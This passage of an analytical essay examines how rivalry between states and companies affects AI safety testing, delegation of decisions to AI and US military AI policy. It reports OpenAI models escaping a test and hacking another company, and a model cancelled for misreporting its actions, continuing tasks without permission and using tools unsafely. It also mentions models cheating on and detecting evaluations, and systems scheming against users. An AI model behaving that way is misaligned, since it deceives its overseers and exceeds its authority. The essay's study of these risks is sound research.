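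On the other hand, shared danger gives each player a reason to want the other to be careful. In the experiment, a rival's Unsafe move threatens you only with losing the race, so matching it is a natural defence. If the same move could ruin you both, matching it would add to the danger you already faced, and you might prefer to slow down in the hope that your rival would follow. The researchers could test which effect is stronger among real players with much the same software, by letting one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings.

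### Cadets, civilians and an algorithm's advice

Armed forces often promise to keep a person in charge of important decisions, but this offers little protection if that person approves whatever the machine recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who had attended university and were no older than 25.

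Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, judging by its wings and tail. The researchers then gave them advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

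| Rounds with AI advice in which the aircraft was identifiable | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages are shares of all such rounds. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed its advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and views of AI. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the source as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing, while the description made little difference to civilians.

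The similar rates of algorithm aversion deserve less weight. The number of rounds is close to what we would expect if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice, including those where the participant's first answer was right. Those participants had no reason to switch, but they would appear in the table's last row as having rejected the advice. The researchers acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

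Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the comparison can't establish that because the groups differed in other ways. The civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets also came from a single country and got 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians.

The study tests a weak point in delegation, and its result is mildly reassuring. It does not test the effect of rivalry, because every participant faced a possible adversary aircraft in every round. Cadets are good stand-ins for the junior officers they will soon become, but senior commanders and ministers decide how much authority to delegate and how much time an operator has to check. An aircraft classifier that makes unintentional errors is also easier to catch than a misaligned system that gives good advice until bad advice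 would serve its goals.

### News of a rival's weapons

Surveys come closer to testing rivalry itself. *AI on the Battlefield?* surveyed 2,500 Americans about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Telling some respondents that other countries were already developing such weapons made them more favourable to the weapons, but did not change their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

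Support rose whether the other countries were rivals or allies, which suggests that fear of an enemy isn't the whole explanation. People may find a weapon more acceptable, or harder to stop, once others are building it. If so, a rise in support after news of a Chinese weapon would overstate the effect of rivalry unless researchers also measured the response to news of an ally's weapon, such as a British one.

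In another experiment, Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues told respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, this made no significant difference to support for using autonomous weapons. The two findings are compatible because this experiment varied who the enemy was, not what weapons the enemy had.

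Opinion polls find larger shifts, but they are not experiments. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 Americans in which 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons, rising to 53 per cent if another country was working on them. An earlier survey by Brookings, a Washington think tank, found a similar rise, from 30 to 45 per cent. Mentioning a rival also gives respondents a reason to say yes. In a poll by ITIF (2026), a US technology policy institute, support was 21 per cent for developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, but 71 per cent when the question gave a reason (to understand the technology and defend against enemies) and asked only about researching and developing them, even if the United States never deployed them.

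The political scientist Michael Horowitz had found that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), an article on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, that leading questions almost always move people's answers. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that many people have no settled opinion, which makes answers to open questions unstable as well. Carpenter's objection is serious for anyone measuring what the public really thinks, but it matters less here, because politicians in a rivalry also present weapons as necessary, and the experiments show that doing so can raise support.

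Greater support for weapons need not mean less support for safety. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent of Americans want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slows AI development. The question did not mention a rival that was catching up, and some respondents might have answered differently if it had. The surveys therefore provide evidence about public tolerance for delegating force to machines, but much less about attitudes to testing. Voters also do not choose weapons programmes, and their views constrain governments only loosely, probably least when a programme is secret.

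*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites a survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because the leader is less able to withdraw it. The respondents included members of the British Parliament, who are much closer to real decision-makers than online volunteers are. If leaders draw the same conclusion, rivalry would give them a reason to give up control deliberately, by building systems that are hard to switch off. However, the effect appeared only in limited circumstances, and people who find such a threat credible may not be willing to make one themselves.

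### Officials in simulated AI crises

Tabletop exercises put more suitable people into more realistic situations but are less controlled. Girven counts 52 runs by RAND, a US research organisation, across nine crisis scenarios involving artificial general intelligence. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The exercises' stated purpose is to prepare officials for such crises, not to predict what they would do.

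*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's top security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response. Such an exercise could test whether rivalry makes governments more hesitant to shut down a rogue system, but only if some groups faced a hostile power that might exploit the shutdown and others faced the same attack without one. Even then, four runs would be too few to separate the effect of the rival from that of the participants' personalities.

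In another RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got there first wanted a more aggressive response. That response would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures, which are also where somebody might raise a safety objection. This may mean that expecting a decisive first-mover advantage makes people hasty, but the participants already held that belief before the exercise. People who hold it may be more hawkish in other ways too, which could explain their haste instead.

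The participants most like real government decision-makers were senior officials who took part in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 of these officials played Cabinet members in each session. They might advise ministers in a real AI crisis, but none of their countries is a leader in the AI race, as the United States and China are.

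### Language models as rival leaders

Language models can play out a crisis hundreds of times at little cost. They are doubtful substitutes for human leaders, but armed forces already use them for planning and analysis, so their behaviour matters even if human leaders would act differently.

Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, each side announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

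GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a developer who had tested the model only in open-ended crises would have thought it too passive, if anything. If rivalry produces more crises with deadlines, tests without them may miss the behaviour that matters most.

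The games also included accidents, in which the software sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and only the side responsible knew it was a mistake. GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war twice, both times when an accident escalated an already extreme choice. If a real AI system acted outside its authorised task during a crisis, its action could look just as deliberate to the other side.

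A much larger study found far fewer nuclear strikes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on many variations of 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, collecting about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, though they threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. In Payne's tournament, by contrast, each model used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent or more of its games. The figures are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to escalate during a game but only one when answering a single question. The models also differed in version, and Payne's faced an opponent that retaliated. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) suggests that models' behaviour can change as a crisis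 goes on. In 90 simulated conflicts with older models, the average score for civilian harm in the attacks they chose rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

Jensen and colleagues come closest to varying the intensity of a conflict. They added sentences saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, and had no significant effect on the other five. The sentences both heightened the threat and suggested the weapon, so we can't tell which mattered. The researchers also asked the same escalation question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

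The study has no human answers to compare with the models', but Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame about a US-China conflict in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That is a reason not to treat simulated leaders as a forecast of what governments would do, and to worry about delegation if commanders come to rely on models' advice.

None of these simulations measures the risk of takeover. A model that orders a nuclear strike as a simulated president is playing a role, and deceiving an opponent in a game is different from deceiving the model's own operators. A more relevant test would make the model an adviser during an AI incident and ask it whether to shut down a malfunctioning military system. Researchers could describe another state as friendly in half the runs and hostile in the rest, and compare how often the model recommended leaving the system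 on.

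## Time and access given to safety testing

Developers can give up safety by testing a model for less time or by letting fewer people examine it. Some of these cuts leave a public record, which is the most direct evidence on whether racing cuts testing short. Nearly all of that record comes from American companies that compete with each other for customers, so it is better evidence of whether testing was rushed than of why.

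### What to count

The simplest measure is the number of days between evaluators receiving the final version of a model and the company releasing it. It has to be the final version because if testers spend two months on an early version and the company then trains the model for another week, nobody has tested the model that users receive.

The number of days given for testing means little if testers have too little access to the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that outside testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on requests. If five teams split 50,000 requests a day equally, each can send 10,000. A thorough test that needs 200,000 requests would then take a team 20 days, and a team with only five days would complete a quarter of it. A useful record would therefore include the number of requests as well as the number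 of days, and whether testers could read the model's reasoning and could publish their findings without the company's permission.

The share of computing power that goes to safety is harder to measure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model rather than training it). So if the monitored work took up a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would use the equivalent of 5 per cent of the total. A rise in the share can also partly reflect more dangerous models. For example, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of its Astra model with tools once it suspected that Astra had critical hacking abilities.

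Delayed and cancelled releases are the hardest of these measures to fake, because the company gives up revenue. But safety may not be the only motive, since a company that is short of computing power also has a reason to slow down. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September 2026, while OpenAI was considering a slowdown, it also stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was straining its computing capacity.

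The number of days or requests allowed for testing does not measure the quality of the tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to tell when they are being evaluated. An extra week of testing such a model may show only how it behaves when it detects a test.

### From six months to a few days

The best-known figures come from an April 2025 Financial Times report, which City AM summarises in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. According to the summary, OpenAI allowed six months to test GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2025 it was giving evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, to test its new models. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests on "near final" versions.

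This comparison covers only two points at a single company. Six months may have been unusually long even in 2023, and it is unclear from the account when the testing periods began to shrink. OpenAI's reply does not fully answer the complaint, because automation can explain why the same tests take less time but not why researchers thought the company had stopped doing some tests properly.

Fifteen months later, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testing that had already shrunk to days in 2025 could hardly fall from weeks to days in 2026, so the two accounts probably concern different testers or companies rather than one continuing decline. The complaints are credible evidence that some testers felt short of time, but poor evidence of how much testing had shrunk across the industry.

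Chan attributed both the short testing periods and the limited access to the fact that companies let evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. This also affects the evidence, because evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to complain publicly about the time it gives them.

### When OpenAI slowed down

Over the following two months, OpenAI slowed its training instead. After its models escaped a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for stronger evidence that its models were aligned. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also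 moving resources to safety.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and would test the model further, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After further evaluations, the company concluded that Astra did reach that level, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed the model by "a certain number of weeks". GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, the day Axios published *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

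On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that, compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission. Jain said it also sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

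These faults are much more relevant to takeover than a tendency to give bad medical advice, because a system that misreports its actions and exceeds its authority does on a small scale what people fear from a misaligned AI. OpenAI found the faults before release and acted on them, even though the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks unaided. This is good evidence that commercial competition does not always override a bad test result.

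OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that competition leaves testing unharmed. OpenAI could cancel the model more easily than most companies could, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. The public also sees only the releases that a company stops, not those that managers approved despite a worrying result. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, longer tests would not have helped, since the warnings already existed.

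| Date | Model | Reported period | What the period covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Six months | Testing before release | City AM |
| April 2025 | New OpenAI models | Days, sometimes under a week | Time given to evaluators | City AM |
| July 2026 | Models from unnamed developers | In some cases days instead of weeks | Time given to outside testers | Axios |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 27 days | From the announcement of extra testing to release | Axios |
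| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | No release | Internal tests led to cancellation | Zeff |

The rows do not form a trend. The 27 days for GPT-6 Astra are counted from an announcement, not from the completion of the final version, and they include engineering work on safeguards. Developers could make such a table far more useful by including in every system card (the document that describes a model's tests) the date outside evaluators received the final version and the date of release.

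### Evaluators inside the companies

Counting days before release also leaves out any danger that arises earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Axios reports that some evaluators want to start work during training.

OpenAI has partly accepted the point. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before OpenAI staff use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. For takeover risk, the time between training a model and first giving it tools inside the company may matter more than the time before customers get it. If a developer shortened the first period and lengthened the second, the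 longer wait before customer release would make it look more careful than it was.

Two arrangements from the autumn of 2026 let outsiders examine AI companies for longer. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would get access much like its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

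Embedded evaluators could make the count of testing days misleading. If someone followed a model through three months of training and then spent two days on the final version, the record would show only the two days. The arrangements also weaken the claim that competition steadily reduces outsiders' access, since two of the fiercest competitors expanded it within about a month of each other. A better test will come when an embedded evaluator objects to a release that the company badly wants.

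### Promises that depend on competitors

Changes to the rules companies publish for themselves can also reveal pressure that doesn't show in a testing period. OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. In April 2025 the company added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", as quoted in Fortune (2025). It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. In May 2026, when it published a separate framework to meet new laws, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

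The clause doesn't distinguish between American and foreign developers, so a Chinese release could trigger it. OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any use of the clause, which would give investigators a date and probably the name of a competitor. But the company could lower its requirements without invoking the clause, by rewriting the framework.

Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did. But in June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, cited the dropped commitments when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

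The two positions are consistent, because a company that thinks stopping alone would only let others get ahead has reason to drop a promise it made alone and ask for a shared one. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar case in a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they blamed "intense competitive pressure". Critics can reply that calling for a global pause requires no sacrifice from a company until other developers agree to it, whereas the abandoned promise could have required a large one.

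Such changes are stronger evidence of competitive pressure than shorter tests, because faster testing software can't explain them. However, they don't show where the pressure comes from. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers also fear that slowing down unilaterally would let China take the lead in AI. Companies may also raise such fears to resist regulation, so their statements are weak evidence unless their behaviour supports them.

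In August 2026, OpenAI announced its pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough and that it had no need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both are American companies that faced the same Chinese competitors and were preparing to sell shares to the public, so state rivalry can't explain why they chose differently. The difference was probably due to OpenAI's recent security breach and its worries about Astra.

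### What the White House Accord audits

Six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control it asks for:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
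- An internal team that checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company acts.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These commitments all concern whether a company's controls work. The Accord adds no regulatory requirements or penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race. A company could probably cut its tests from four weeks to four days and still satisfy the auditors if its controls worked as described.

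Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". According to Basu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The agreement's text leaves room for later laws.

The signing of the accord is a poor indicator. It required little of the companies, and the wording on unintended hacking followed incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed, so those incidents explain the wording better than relations with China do. A government might also want such an accord because it avoids firm limits, whether or not that government feared China. Evidence of how the accord works in practice would be more useful, especially a case in which an outside auditor found a safety control inadequate and the company held back a model until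 engineers had fixed it.

### Thirty days instead of ninety

Governments can set testing periods too. In May 2026 a draft executive order proposed giving the US government 90 days to review the most capable new models. Trump signed the order on 2 June with the period cut to 30 days. PPC Land, a trade news site, cites an industry consultant who says Trump put off signing the 90-day version after objections from industry, including Sacks.

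This two-thirds cut in a proposed review period is dated, and its reported cause is lobbying. Companies may have cited China in private, but the account does not establish this. The direction of change is also open to dispute, because no such review had existed since Trump abolished his predecessor's rules in January 2025, so a 30-day review is still an increase. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the order and the national security memorandum that followed it as more cautious, although both also call for faster adoption of AI. Small Wars Journal, as described earlier, interpreted the same memorandum as a turn towards speed.

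Outsiders can't yet check how the reviews work. The administration finished the voluntary review framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics of the secrecy warned the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In September a group of advocates asked the president to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Unless he does, researchers will have no official record of how long the government spends reviewing each model, and that record would be among the best evidence on how state rivalry affects testing.

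### Whether state rivalry is to blame

At least three developments could have shortened testing even if China had no AI companies at all. Each would leave different traces.

Automated testing should shorten the time spent on testing without reducing the number of tests. An investigator could list the dangers that each system card covers and count the trials for each one. If the list stayed as long while testing time fell, automation would be a good explanation. If the company had stopped testing rigorously for some dangers, as some OpenAI researchers said in 2025 that OpenAI had for biological weapons, automation would not fully explain the drop.

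More frequent releases reduce the days of testing per model, but not necessarily the days of testing per year. A company that releases one model a year and tests it for 60 days does as much testing as a company that releases six and tests each for ten. Whether the second company is less safe depends on how much each model differs from the one before. A small update may need only a short check, but Jain's account of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that even a model with a small change in version number can be less honest than its predecessor.

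Commercial competition is the hardest factor to separate from state rivalry, because both produce the same haste, often at the same time. City AM names three American companies, Google, Meta and xAI, as the competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model that January, three months before City AM's report, but a comparison between 2023 and 2025 can't show whether testing shrank before or after R1. Even a sharp drop right after R1 would be ambiguous, because DeepSeek threatened both American sales and American confidence in the country's lead.

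Different events carry different threats, and this offers a way to tell the two causes apart.

| Event | Threatens a company's sales | Threatens national security |
|---|---|---|
| An American competitor launches a stronger model | Yes | No |
| A Chinese company launches a stronger model worldwide | Yes | Yes |
| The Chinese armed forces reveal a stronger system that is not for sale | No | Yes |

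If American companies shortened safety testing after launches by domestic competitors, but didn't shorten it further after equally strong Chinese launches, commercial competition would be enough to explain the change. If they shortened it after a Chinese military advance that involved no commercial product, state rivalry would be the more likely cause. State rivalry would have to affect testing through governments, for instance if officials pressed a company to deliver a model sooner, so models bought by the armed forces are the first place to look for this effect.

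A comparison group would help to remove the effects of automation and busier schedules. Suppose that after a Chinese advance, American companies cut the testing of models with strong hacking skills from 30 days to 20, and the testing of their image generators from 30 to 27. Automation and busier schedules would affect both kinds of model, so the best estimate of the response to China would be the difference between the two cuts, which is seven days. This method works only if automation shortens both kinds of testing about equally, which it may not.

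State rivalry could also lengthen the wait before release. A government worried about foreign hackers may ask companies to let it examine a model first, as the US government does through its voluntary framework. In the same month, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. Whether this made takeover less likely depends on what happened during the delay, because a model closed to the public can still run inside the company. Release dates alone could therefore overstate how much caution rivalry produced.

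Changes in Chinese and American developers' testing periods after an advance by the other country would be more informative than a comparison of their average testing periods. Both groups face state rivalry, so a difference in averages would more likely reflect their laws, their computing power or how close their models are to the frontier. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which nobody can recall, so a week of testing before release means something different for them. If testing periods in both countries shrank more after the other's breakthroughs than after equally large domestic ones, commercial competition would be a poor explanation.

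This comparison needs dates from both countries, and enough releases before and after each advance that one unusual model can't determine the result. GPT-6 Astra would distort any small sample. Its timing in August and September 2026 depended on a security breach and a hacking threshold. An investigator who didn't know this might attribute the delay to something China did that summer.

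## How fast armed forces hand decisions to AI

Delegation to AI matters most in armed forces, because they control weapons and because an officer who expects a faster enemy has a reason to stop approving each step. In 2026 the United States loosened several rules on military AI and gave competition with other states as one reason. Outsiders know much less about how many decisions US officers have handed to AI.

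### Drones, targeting software and agents

Debates about military AI often lump together three kinds of delegation: guidance on a single drone, targeting software, and general-purpose agents. A drone's guidance software recognises a target, navigates without GPS or completes an attack after the radio link fails. Targeting software combines reports from satellites, drones and other sensors, proposes targets and matches them with weapons. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. General-purpose agents are language models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will adopt them over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyber operations.

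Drone guidance is the least relevant to takeover because the software does one task, controls one warhead and is usually destroyed along with it. A bad classifier can kill the wrong people, but it has no way to gain further power.

Targeting software has much wider influence, because the same program affects thousands of strikes and commanders see the battlefield partly through its display. Agents can also pursue a goal over many steps, write code and move through networks. Foreign Policy notes that the kind of model they run on has already lied to and schemed against its users. The categories can also merge, as when US Central Command ran Anthropic's model Claude inside Maven during the 2026 war with Iran. A large drone fleet would matter for takeover mainly if one program, or an agent controlling that program, could command the whole fleet.

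The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, focuses on weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), the directive's official text, excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so a language model that draws up a target list for an officer to approve falls largely outside the directive.

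*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes classifying as a weapon any software that can select and engage targets. A House committee wants the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that recommends targets or helps plan operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for keeping the existing categories but points out that it is unclear where AI agents belong in them.

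### What Washington changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memos that the law firm Holland & Knight sums up as a "wartime-speed" agenda in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Most of their language was about urgency, but a few provisions changed procedures. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery unless a law imposes it, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Under the strategy, the department must also adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).

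Accounts differ on whether the January strategy weakened the rule on human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the strategy "apparently removed" a requirement for operators to exercise appropriate judgment. But months later, Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) described the requirement as an established part of Directive 3000.09, so it probably survived.

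The requirement is also weaker than many people think. Nobody has defined an "appropriate" level of judgment, and American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects a US colonel who believed that the 2012 version required a person to authorise every attack. In June 2026 a defence official made a similar claim in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, by the news site NOTUS, that under the directive a human "has always been in the loop", but such assurances are poor evidence of what the rules require.

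In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record, which gives it stable funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command (the headquarters for a region or type of operation) already used it. The decision therefore did more to make Maven permanent than to spread it.

In April, the Pentagon reportedly approved a new targeting doctrine that includes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The text is secret, but *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a company blog post, summarizes a Bloomberg report on it. If the account is accurate, this may be the most important change of the year, because it moves people from approving actions to watching them, and applies to targeting software rather than a single drone. However, a doctrine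 that allows such systems doesn't prove that anyone uses them.

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. He told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also required that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems, and ordered standard testing methods within 120 days. Kane and Chaudhry object that the order named no office to do the checking and provided no money for it. Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year afterwards.

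That deadline fell on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December, so it is unknown whether one exists or what it changes. It may have issued one unannounced, as it did with the targeting doctrine. In June, Small Wars Journal suggested that the new version might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems while keeping a person in the loop for lethal ones. For takeover risk, it matters more whether the update covers targeting software and agents. If it does, it could be stricter than the 2023 version even if it makes individual drones easier to approve.

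The most recent step is a new headquarters for drones, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. It is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its predecessor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, started in late 2025 with $225 million. The group's budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much.

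### How much of this comes from rivalry

Trump cited rivalry in NSPM-11, complaining that competitors had continued to deploy military AI while American bureaucracy slowed adoption. But he also blamed dependence on single suppliers, which would be a problem even without a rival.

Technical progress was already a reason to hand more decisions to AI. In February 2024, under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, told The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. American officials also already saw China as their main military competitor in January 2023, when they revised Directive 3000.09 and kept its senior reviews, so rivalry with China alone can't explain the sharp change in policy in 2026. The change of government and the improvement in the models are obvious parts of the explanation.

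### The dispute with Anthropic

Until early 2026, one limit on military delegation to AI came from a supplier, Anthropic, whose contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight.

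When a military has several AI suppliers, each has less leverage over it. According to Fudan University, the real limits then come from procurement terms and the rules of classified networks rather than company policies. Google's reported agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", though it also includes language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Such language has little effect unless the company can see how the Pentagon uses the model, which is difficult on a classified network.

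Another provision of NSPM-11 affects takeover risk more directly than Anthropic's two limits do. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. This stops a supplier from switching off a system during a battle, and it may also make sabotage harder. But if Anthropic or OpenAI discovered that a deployed model was misaligned, it would need officials' agreement to withdraw the model, possibly during a war in which they wanted to keep using it.

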